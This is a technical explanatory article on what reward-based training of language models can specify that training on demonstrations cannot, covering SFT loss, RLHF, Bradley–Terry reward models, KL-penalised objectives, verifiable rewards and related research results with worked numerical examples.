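# What reward-based training can specify that demonstrations cannot

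## How training from demonstrations and from rewards works

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or another model write examples of the desired answers, called demonstrations, and the model learns to reproduce them. In reward-based training, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most assistants go through both kinds of training. Researchers disagree about whether rewards can specify anything that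 demonstrations cannot.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two chatbots wrote from the same prompt in February 2025. One keeps to rhyming couplets and the other is looser. Most readers can say which they prefer, but few could have written it. If a company asks such readers to write demonstrations, it will collect mediocre poems, and a model that copies them faithfully will write mediocre poems too. If the company instead asks the same readers to choose between pairs of poems, their choices might push the model towards poems that none of them could write. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that training from human judgments relies on good behaviour being easier to identify than to demonstrate. Researchers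 call this difference the generation–verification gap. The gap alone does not show that demonstrations cannot produce better poems, since the company could also hire poets or copy a stronger model.

### Learning from demonstrations

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a distribution over complete answers to any prompt. Each time it is asked a question, it samples an answer from that distribution. Training from demonstrations and training from rewards both move probability from some answers to others.

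SFT does so by making the demonstrations more probable. For a prompt x and a demonstration made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) is

SFT loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

where p is the model in training. If a demonstration has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 3.22. Most of it comes from the token that the model found unlikely, and that is where training pushes hardest. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, explains, developers usually count only the tokens of the answer and leave out those of the prompt, so the model learns to respond and does not learn to imitate the user.

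The loss depends on alternatives to the demonstration only indirectly. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the demonstration's probability lowers the total probability of all other answers, but no term in the loss distinguishes an alternative that is nearly as good from one that is terrible.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies the missing grades. Its best-known recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three stages:

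1. The contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with the SFT loss. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer in a pair the contractors would prefer.
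3. On about 31,000 further prompts the fine-tuned model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to raise the score.

The last stage needed no human labels because the reward model could grade as many new answers as the researchers generated. They could also collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and train a new reward model.

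A reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Nobody tells it what that number should be. In early experiments Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so they asked people to pick the best of several answers instead. To get from choices to scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

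P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice, so the loss is about 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and about 1.31 if it trails by 1.

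The formula uses only the differences between rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards changes neither the predicted preferences nor the outcome of the later training. A learned reward therefore gives the order of the answers to a prompt and the gaps between them, but not how good any of them is in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, and chose to give the contractors' demonstrations an average score of 0.

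The formula also assumes that every answer can be placed on a single scale, but people's preferences do not always fit one. Lambert notes that preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. People also disagree with each other, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time.

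### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can score the answers. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, run code against unit tests, or check that a reply uses only lowercase letters, as instructed. A reward computed in this way is called a verifiable reward. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the training loop as otherwise the same. The model writes answers, something scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Lambert also considers verifiable rewards much less likely than reward models to produce rising scores while the answers get worse. However, they don't cover tasks such as writing a good poem, because no program can check whether a poem is good. Lambert's *Lecture 1* credits R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making verifiable rewards popular,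 and says that training recipes since InstructGPT use a larger share of their computing power on this kind of training.

### The KL penalty and the reward-tilted distribution

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if training only maximizes reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or divides it among answers that tie for the highest score. This would happen even with a perfect reward. If one goldfish poem scored highest, the model would write that same poem every time it was asked for one.

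RLHF therefore charges the model for moving away from its starting point, the reference model, which is usually the model that SFT produced. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = the average of log(P(y) / Q(y)) over answers y drawn from P

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Writing p for the model in training and ref for the reference model, KL-penalised training tries to maximise

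average reward of answers drawn from p − β × KL(p ‖ ref)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a larger β means less drift. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty partly to keep the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model was accurate. In their experiments on style, they asked people to judge only whether a story continuation was cheerful or vivid, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Coherence and relevance therefore came from the reference model rather than the reward.

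The objective has an exact solution, the reward-tilted distribution:

tilted(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with the rewards and reference probabilities below. With β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each reference probability by its factor gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to 2.79. Dividing each product by this sum gives the fourth column.

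| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 1, the tilted distribution scores higher than the obvious alternatives. It has an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a total of 1.03. A model that stays at the reference has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, for a total of 0.7. A model that always gives answer C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. Halving β halves the penalty for the same drift from the reference, and the best answer's share of the tilted distribution rises from about half to four fifths.

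Because of this multiplication, an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real models rarely assign exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect. With β = 1, an answer that the reference model gives one time in a billion would need a reward about 21 points higher than a common answer's to become equally likely.

Best-of-N is a cruder method with a similar effect. It draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With N = 4 in the example, C is kept whenever it appears at least once in the four draws, which happens 59% of the time; B is kept 35% of the time and A 6%. Developers can leave the model unchanged and apply this selection each time somebody uses it. They can also fine-tune the model on the selected answers with the ordinary SFT loss, a procedure that Lambert calls rejection sampling and that DeepSeek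 used as one stage of R1's training. The model then learns from demonstrations that were selected by a reward, so training from demonstrations and training from rewards can overlap.

Not all reward training uses the penalty. Lambert reports that by 2026 several recipes for models that use software tools had dropped it, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In his group's recipe for such a model, a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version set β to zero. The tilted distribution is not the optimum for these models, but it still describes standard RLHF and allows an exact comparison with SFT.

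### Two directions of the same measure

SFT and KL-penalised reward training each pull the model towards a target distribution, and the KL divergence measures the distance in both cases, but from opposite ends. For SFT the target is the distribution of the demonstrations, here called data. By definition,

KL(data ‖ p) = average of log data(y) − average of log p(y), over demonstrations y

Training cannot change the first average, because it does not depend on the model. The second average, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss, so lowering the loss is the same as lowering this divergence. Researchers call this direction the forward KL because it averages over the target.

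For reward training, start from the divergence between the model and the tilted distribution, and replace log tilted(y) with log ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z:

KL(p ‖ tilted) = KL(p ‖ ref) − (average reward) / β + log Z

Multiplying the right-hand side by −β gives the penalised objective, apart from a constant, so raising the objective lowers the divergence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof and adds that the solution is unique, because the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This divergence is the reverse KL, which averages over the model's own answers, so the training is on-policy.

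The two directions of KL divergence penalize different mistakes. Forward KL penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything in the demonstrations, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The model therefore has to cover everything in the data, including errors. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people hold. If half of the demonstrations repeated it, the SFT optimum would repeat it in half of its answers. Reverse KL penalizes a model for producing answers that are rare under the target distribution, and penalizes it much less for leaving out some good answers.

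Forward and reverse KL can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose the target gives 49.5% to each of two good answers and 1% to a bad one. A narrow model gives 98% to the first good answer and 1% to each of the others. An even model gives a third to each answer, so it is wrong a third of the time. Forward KL is 1.59 for the narrow model and 0.36 for the even one, so minimising it favours the even model, which errs more often but omits nothing. Reverse KL is 0.63 for the narrow model and 0.91 for the even one, so minimising it favours the narrow model. Reverse KL's tolerance for omission is one reason to expect reward training to reduce the variety of a model's answers.

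The KL penalty also has a direction, but it compares the model with the reference model, whereas the divergence in the proof compares the model with the tilted distribution. Developers normally use a reverse KL penalty, which discourages answers that the reference model would rarely give. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tested both directions on mathematics problems with a small open model and found that the reverse penalty worked better. The paper suggests that the forward penalty, which penalizes the loss of anything the reference model might have written, kept the answers too random.

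### Specifying a property and reaching it

The optima described so far are where training would end if it succeeded completely. Korbak and colleagues argue for separating the task of defining the desired distribution from the task of getting a model to approximate it. Their example is a chatbot that must never curse. The target distribution gives every text that contains a curse word a probability of zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to one. A model trained towards that target may still curse now and then, because training stopped early or because no setting of the network's parameters matches the target exactly. The objective still specifies that the chatbot never curses, in the sense that a model at the optimum never would.

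Ziegler and colleagues measured such a shortfall. In one experiment, they replaced the human judges with a program that scored how positive a text was. Since they knew the reward exactly, they could estimate the tilted distribution's expected reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, their model earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same distance from the reference model. Longer training toward the same target closed most of the gap.

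Different methods can also train a model toward the same target. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the tilted distribution so that a model can learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. In theory, their method has the same optimum as RLHF, but it takes experiments to find out whether it gets equally close in practice.

The SFT objective can also be only loosely related to what people want. Its optimum is a model that matches the distribution of the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model for sixteen passes through their data. After the first pass, it became worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving.

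The claim that demonstrations cannot teach a model to write a better goldfish poem could therefore mean two things. It could mean that even a model that reached the SFT optimum would not write well, however large or well chosen the collection of poems. Or it could mean that the poems a company can collect, and the training it can afford, will not produce a model that writes well. An argument about optima bears on the first claim. An experiment that compares two trained models bears most directly on the second, because a model that falls short may have had the wrong target or may not have reached the right one.

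## The case that rewards can specify more than demonstrations

A reward scores every answer a model could write, including those nobody has ever written, while a demonstration records one answer that someone produced. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, and ten thousand demonstrations pick out ten thousand good ones and leave the rest unranked.

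Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with summaries in *RLHF Deciphered*. With SFT, a developer trains the model to imitate good summaries without defining what makes them good. RLHF tries to recover the standard behind people's judgments and then trains the model to meet it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, goes further, arguing that imitation can teach anything people can demonstrate but nothing they can only judge. Verma's example is a model fine-tuned on thousands of expert search sessions, in which the expert often found the first results thin and searched again. On a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that examples cannot teach when to stop searching, because someone would have to demonstrate every situation the model might meet. This conclusion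 seems too strong, because language models do apply demonstrated behaviour to new questions, and the failure of one dataset does not show that a better one would fail. How far the claim holds depends on the property being taught.

### Behaviour that people can judge but not perform

The best-known example is a simulated robot's backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Their robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg. To demonstrate a backflip, a person would have to choose the force at every joint, moment by moment, in a body quite unlike their own.

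Hopper began by moving at random. Every so often, the system showed a person two one- or two-second clips of Hopper's movements, and the person chose the one that looked more like a backflip. As in RLHF, a reward model learned from these choices and supplied the reward for training the robot. To save effort, the researchers trained several reward models and asked mainly about pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed.

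OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again. The training used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. The formula worked, but they found the resulting flip a lot less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. They used 800 comparisons to teach another robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in a driving game to stay level with other cars.

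The researchers supplied the feedback for these new behaviours themselves and judged success by watching videos, so the backflip shows that the method can work but not how reliably. The same paper has firmer evidence from eight standard robotics tasks with known rewards. Robots trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. On six of the tasks, the comparisons came from outside contractors.

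People also had to keep judging the agent's current behavior throughout training. If the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies went on indefinitely.

A backflip can still be learned from demonstrations. Once one robot can do it, recordings of its joint forces can serve as demonstrations for another. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught the same backflip from one video combined with human ratings. Christiano and colleagues lacked a competent first performer. Unlimited demonstrations from one would have been enough to teach the backflip, but no number of attempts by people at the controls would have been.

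The advantage of judging work over doing it also depends on how well people judge. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

### What counts as wrong

Correct demonstrations show a learner which answers are right, but not which are wrong. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that this leaves the learner dependent on the demonstrator's choice of examples. A careless or hostile demonstrator can mislead the learner using only correct answers, by leaving out the examples that would have exposed a wrong rule. A learner that can try its own answers and find out whether they are right is much harder to mislead, because truthful feedback will expose any wrong rule it tests.

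Suppose a hospital trains a model to answer questions about drug doses and wants every answer to state the unit, so that "5 mg" is right and "5" is wrong. Its pharmacists always write the unit, so their demonstrations fit this rule, but they also fit a laxer rule that accepts both answers. More demonstrations like these wouldn't help, because a correct answer is no evidence that a different answer is wrong. But if the model writes "5" and a pharmacist gives it a low score, that score rules out the laxer rule.

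The pharmacists can fill some gaps with more demonstrations, such as examples about children if all their existing ones concern adults. But no correct answer they add can show that bare numbers are forbidden.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that has to decide whether a language model ever produces a false statement. The set of true statements is one of a list of candidate sets. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. They prove that for most lists, no detector is guaranteed to settle on the right answer, however long it runs, but that a detector can succeed for every list if it also receives false statements labelled as false.

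However, detecting errors is harder than avoiding them. Karbasi and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which shows that in the same setting an algorithm can always learn to produce new true statements from true examples alone. For example, as long as the dose model keeps writing units, its answers are right under both rules, so it does not have to distinguish between them.

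SFT does not guarantee that the model will keep writing units. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a pair of rules with the same structure. A model with the lowest possible SFT loss has to copy the demonstrations on the training questions, but the loss does not constrain its answers to new ones. A model that follows the lax rule on every new question and answers "5" therefore fits the data as well as one that follows the strict rule. The paper shows that, for any number of demonstrations, there is a distribution of questions on which some model with the lowest possible loss is almost always wrong. This is a worst case over all models that fit the data. A real language model generalises from patterns, so it would most likely go on writing "5 mg".

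Joshi and colleagues also give a learning method that avoids the failure without any feedback on its own answers. It starts with equally weighted candidate rules and gives the answer for which the rules that accept it have the most total weight. After each demonstration, it discards any rule that rejects the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of any remaining rule that rejects the method's answer. Both dose rules accept "5 mg" and only one accepts "5", so the method writes "5 mg". If there are 1,024 candidate rules, including the true one, the method makes at most 10 mistakes. Correct demonstrations can therefore be enough to produce good answers, even when they cannot show which other answers are bad.

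Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider demonstrators who make errors, unlike Goldberg's careless demonstrator, who only leaves things out. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner needs well over a thousand demonstrations to detect this slight majority and so find out which answer is right. Halving the demonstrator's margin over 50% quadruples the number needed. With a truthful reward, the learner could identify the right answer after trying just one of the two.

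### Correctness that many answers share

A programmer can sort a list of names in many ways, and for most purposes any program that passes the tests is good enough. A reward based on the tests gives all such programs the same score, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce the demonstrators' distribution of programs, including their variable names and spacing. Goldberg calls this the diversity argument for rewards and doubts that it matters much, because supervised learning works very well in practice.

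*SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications of what a program should do. Its test-based rewards reinforce any answer that scores well, whether or not that answer appears in the training data. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers passes with a reward of 1 and the others fail with rewards of 0, the passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) notes a similar structure in direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for learning directly from comparisons,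 where the rejected answer gives the model a direction to move away from.

The gap between demonstrations and rewards depends on questions having several correct answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of feedback. The learner may see every correct answer to a question, see just one of them, or give its own answer and find out only whether it is correct. SFT resembles seeing one correct answer, and a verifiable reward resembles checking one's own. A demonstration shows that all other answers are wrong if the question has exactly one correct answer, but if there are several, it leaves open whether the learner's own, different answer was also correct. In a related setting, *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that when no candidate rule fits the data perfectly, the three kinds of feedback lead to three different rates of error.

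*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that imitates n correct worked solutions with one that learns from n right-or-wrong labels on solutions sampled from the pretrained model. In the worst case, the gap between the imitator's reward and the best achievable reward shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while a simple method that uses the labels shrinks the gap at a rate of 1/n. Cutting the gap to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many worked solutions but only 10 times as many labels.

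The proof assumes that the pretrained model solves the same problem in varied ways and fairly often does better than its own average. Variety hurts imitation because the imitating model has to learn differences between solutions that don't affect correctness. In experiments on mathematics problems with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, imitation did worse when the pretrained model's solutions were more varied. Both shortfalls still go to zero as n grows, so imitation would succeed here with unlimited demonstrations, but it needs more data to do as well.

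### Trade-offs that a developer can adjust

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that people who compared summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and that the trained models ended up writing summaries of the greatest length allowed. A developer who wants shorter ones can keep the learned measure of quality and subtract a charge for length:

reward = quality − λ × length

The number λ says how much quality an extra word has to add to be worth including. For three invented summaries of the same article, the rewards are:

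| Summary | Quality | Words | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Medium | 8 | 50 | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Long | 9 | 100 | 9 | 4 | −1 |

The long summary gets the highest reward when length isn't penalized, the medium one when λ = 0.05, and the short one when λ = 0.1. In the reward-tilted distribution, the length penalty multiplies each summary's probability by exp(−λ × length / β). With β = 1 and λ = 0.05, twenty extra words that add no value cut a summary's probability to 37% of what it would otherwise be. The developer can adjust the trade-off by changing λ and training again, without collecting new judgments.

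To do the same with demonstrations, the developer would need a new set of summaries for each value of λ. It would also be hard to explain to writers exactly how much an extra word must improve a summary to justify including it. Labelling each demonstration with its length, so that users can ask for a length, would avoid some of this work. But a fixed length is a cruder instruction than a penalty per word, which allows a long summary for an article that needs one.

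Rewards for AI agents now include penalties of this kind. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model for command-line tasks, goes through SFT and then reinforcement learning that rewards tasks a program can confirm as complete. On long tasks, the training also penalizes unnecessary computation and violations of the user's constraints. Setlur and colleagues combine correctness and speed in a single reward, which gives a correct solution one point for every token left in the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a correct solution that takes 200 tokens earns about 800 points, one that takes 700 earns about 300, and a failure earns nothing. The expert's worked solutions in their comparison are all correct, but some are slow, and a perfect imitator would produce slow solutions as often as the expert did.

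### What unlimited demonstrations would change

Unlimited demonstrations could come from people a developer can hire, or from an ideal demonstrator who can produce whatever the developer wants.

| Property | Unlimited demonstrations from available people | Unlimited demonstrations from an ideal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour people can judge but not perform (backflip) | Fail | Succeed |
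| What counts as wrong (a dose without its unit) | Can teach right answers, but not which others are wrong | Can teach right answers, but not which others are wrong |
| Correctness that many answers share (programs that pass tests) | Succeed, but at a higher cost | Succeed, but at a higher cost |
| Adjustable trade-off (quality − λ × length) | Only approximate the chosen λ, and need a new set for each value | Succeed, but need a new set for each value |

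The line between right and wrong answers is the only thing an ideal demonstrator cannot show a model, and the model can still learn to answer correctly without it. The case for rewards is therefore fairly narrow as a claim about what any set of demonstrations could achieve. It is much stronger as a claim about the demonstrations developers can get, since ideal demonstrators are rare and new datasets are expensive. Goldberg puts more emphasis on teaching a model to admit ignorance, because the right answer then depends on what the model knows, which the demonstrator cannot see.

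### Demonstrations and evaluations

One objection is that supervised methods can also learn from bad answers, so the advantages described here are not unique to reinforcement learning. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for mathematics, called negative-aware fine-tuning. The model answers each question several times, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Rejection sampling would discard the wrong answers, but negative-aware fine-tuning learns from both kinds.

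If the model solves a question with probability s, its distribution of answers is a mixture of its right answers and its wrong ones:

old(y) = s × right(y) + (1 − s) × wrong(y)

The goal is a new model p that matches the distribution of right answers. Putting p in place of right(y) and rearranging gives the distribution of wrong answers that p implies:

implied wrong(y) = (old(y) − s × p(y)) / (1 − s)

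NFT trains this implied distribution to give high probability to the wrong answers, using the same kind of loss as SFT. Suppose the model solves a question half the time and gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If p is the new model's probability of giving that wrong answer, the answer's implied probability is (0.3 − 0.5p) / 0.5, or 0.6 − p. Training raises this implied probability, which it can do only by lowering p.

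On models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, NFT did significantly better than rejection sampling and matched or beat GRPO. Chen and colleagues prove that NFT and GRPO make equivalent updates when each one uses fresh answers from the current model. The objection is therefore right that a supervised loss can achieve this.

But NFT depends on a program that marks the model's own answers, and those marks are evaluations, not demonstrations. A demonstration shows a model what somebody produced, while an evaluation grades an output, whoever produced it. Goldberg makes the same distinction, counting any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning. Others use the term more narrowly. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves it for online training, in which the model interacts with an environment as it learns. That excludes DPO on a fixed set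 of comparisons, even though every comparison is an evaluation. Goldberg's definition suits the question of what training can specify because it classifies methods by the information the model receives, not by the algorithm that processes it.

Rejection sampling uses both demonstrations and rewards, because its demonstrations are answers that a reward has already selected. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the SFT loss does not depend on whether people wrote the answers or a reward selected them, though the two kinds of answers carry different information. With enough selected answers, SFT can have the same optimum as reward training, but the data still leave out the answers that failed.

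If an experiment compares SFT on weak human demonstrations with reinforcement learning that uses a checker and many extra samples, it changes both the data and the algorithm. Chen and colleagues gave all their methods the same kind of checker. They attribute most of the gap between rejection sampling and reinforcement learning to the wrong answers that rejection sampling discards, not to any inherent superiority of reinforcement learning.

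## The case that demonstrations can carry the same information

Under a KL penalty, every reward has an optimal distribution of answers, and almost every distribution of answers is optimal for some reward. SFT on enough samples from a reward's optimal distribution would therefore have the same target model as training on the reward itself. Researchers who stress this equivalence accept that reward training often works better in practice, but they attribute the advantage to how models learn rather than to what a reward can express.

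### Translating between rewards and distributions

The reward-tilted distribution turns a reward into a distribution. To go the other way, take any distribution p that gives some probability to exactly the answers that the reference model might give, and define

r(y) = β × log(p(y) / ref(y))

Tilting the reference model by this reward multiplies ref(y) by p(y)/ref(y), which gives p(y). These values already sum to one, so p is the optimum of KL-penalised training on this reward. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the same rearrangement.

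In the earlier example with β = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 changed the reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. If a developer instead has no rewards, only a very large set of demonstrations in which answers A, B and C appear in those final proportions, the SFT optimum is the same distribution. The formula also recovers the rewards as −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original rewards minus 1.03, and subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the optimal distribution.

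Demonstrations can even carry evidence about wrong answers if the developer knows how the demonstrations were produced. The fact that the pharmacists always write "5 mg" doesn't by itself show whether a bare "5" is acceptable. But if their answers were fair samples from a tilted distribution, and the reference model wrote bare numbers half the time, the absence of "5" from a thousand demonstrations would be strong evidence that it has a low reward. Real pharmacists may just have a habit of writing units, in which case its absence proves little.

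The equivalence shows that a suitable dataset exists in principle, but not whether anyone can make it. A developer who already has the reward can produce the demonstrations mechanically, by drawing answers from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp((r − highest r) / β). In the example, this keeps every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As, or about 38% of all draws, and the kept answers follow the tilted distribution. If only one answer in a billion were good, each useful demonstration would take about a billion draws. A developer without the reward needs a person or a model that can already do the task, which Christiano and colleagues lacked for the backflip.

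When a program can mark answers right or wrong, the model can write its own demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the probability s that a model answers a question correctly. Ordinary reward training raises the average of s, while maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, would raise the average of log s. The two are related by

log s = −(1 − s) − (1 − s)²/2 − (1 − s)³/3 − …

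Ordinary reward training keeps only the first term. The paper proves that the update for the full series is the average SFT update over the model's own correct answers. Wrong answers only reduce noise in the estimate. Relative to ordinary reward training, likelihood gives harder questions more weight, so a question the model solves 1% of the time counts 50 times as much as one it solves half the time. On mathematics problems with a perfect checker, a method that approximates the full series used repeated attempts up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO. Demonstrations are enough for this objective, but the checker has to select them, and the model has to keep writing new ones as it changes.

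### What a reward model can add to its data

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on a dataset can add information about what the data measure. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies it to RLHF. The reward model is trained on human comparisons of answers, so its grades of new answers contain no new human judgments. A method that trains directly on the comparisons, such as DPO, has all the information that RLHF has, and RLHF may lose some of it in processing.

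Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the detour through a reward model makes no difference. They treat the logarithm of a language model's probability for an answer as a reward. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

so a developer can fit the language model to the comparisons directly. The two-stage route fits a separate reward model first and then looks for the language model with the highest average reward plus a bonus for randomness. The best such model gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). If people prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the direct route makes A three times as probable as B. The two-stage route finds a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.10, and taking the exponential gives the same ratio of three to one.

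The proof assumes that the reward models and the language models can represent the same set of reward functions. This assumption is less artificial than it sounds, because developers usually build a reward model from the same network as the language model. The proof also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum at both stages. In the first version of the theorem, the bonus for randomness replaces the reference model. A second version restores the reference model and shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if the network can represent that optimum exactly. Neither version needs a large or varied set of comparisons.

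The theorem compares two ways of using the same preference data. Offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons, while online training uses a reward model to grade new answers. Both methods use data that includes rejected answers, so the theorem does not compare demonstrations with evaluations.

For demonstrations, Swamy and colleagues prove a narrower result about SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer each demonstration to one of its own answers. A simplified version of SPIN makes, on average, exactly the same update as SFT. Lowering the probability of the model's own answers in proportion to how often it gives them has no average effect, because the probabilities must still sum to one, so ungraded samples add nothing to the demonstrations.

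The data-processing argument also applies when a developer learns a reward from demonstrations, because that reward cannot contain more information than the demonstrations do. The argument doesn't show that demonstrations contain as much information as comparisons. It also doesn't apply to a unit test that runs on each new program, or to people who keep judging a robot as it improves, because both add information from outside the dataset.

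### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. One version, inverse Q-learning, looks for Q-values. A Q-value is the total reward to expect from choosing a particular token now and continuing well afterwards. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is a special case of this method. The proof assumes that rewards for later tokens count as much as rewards for earlier ones, and that no extra term restricts the reward. Minimising the SFT loss is then the same as fitting Q-values to the demonstrations, and each token's log-probability breaks down as

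log p(token) = reward for the token + value of the text after it − value of the text before it

where the value of a text is a measure of the reward still to come. When the log-probabilities are added up over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the answer's total reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt. An SFT model therefore contains an implicit reward for every token.

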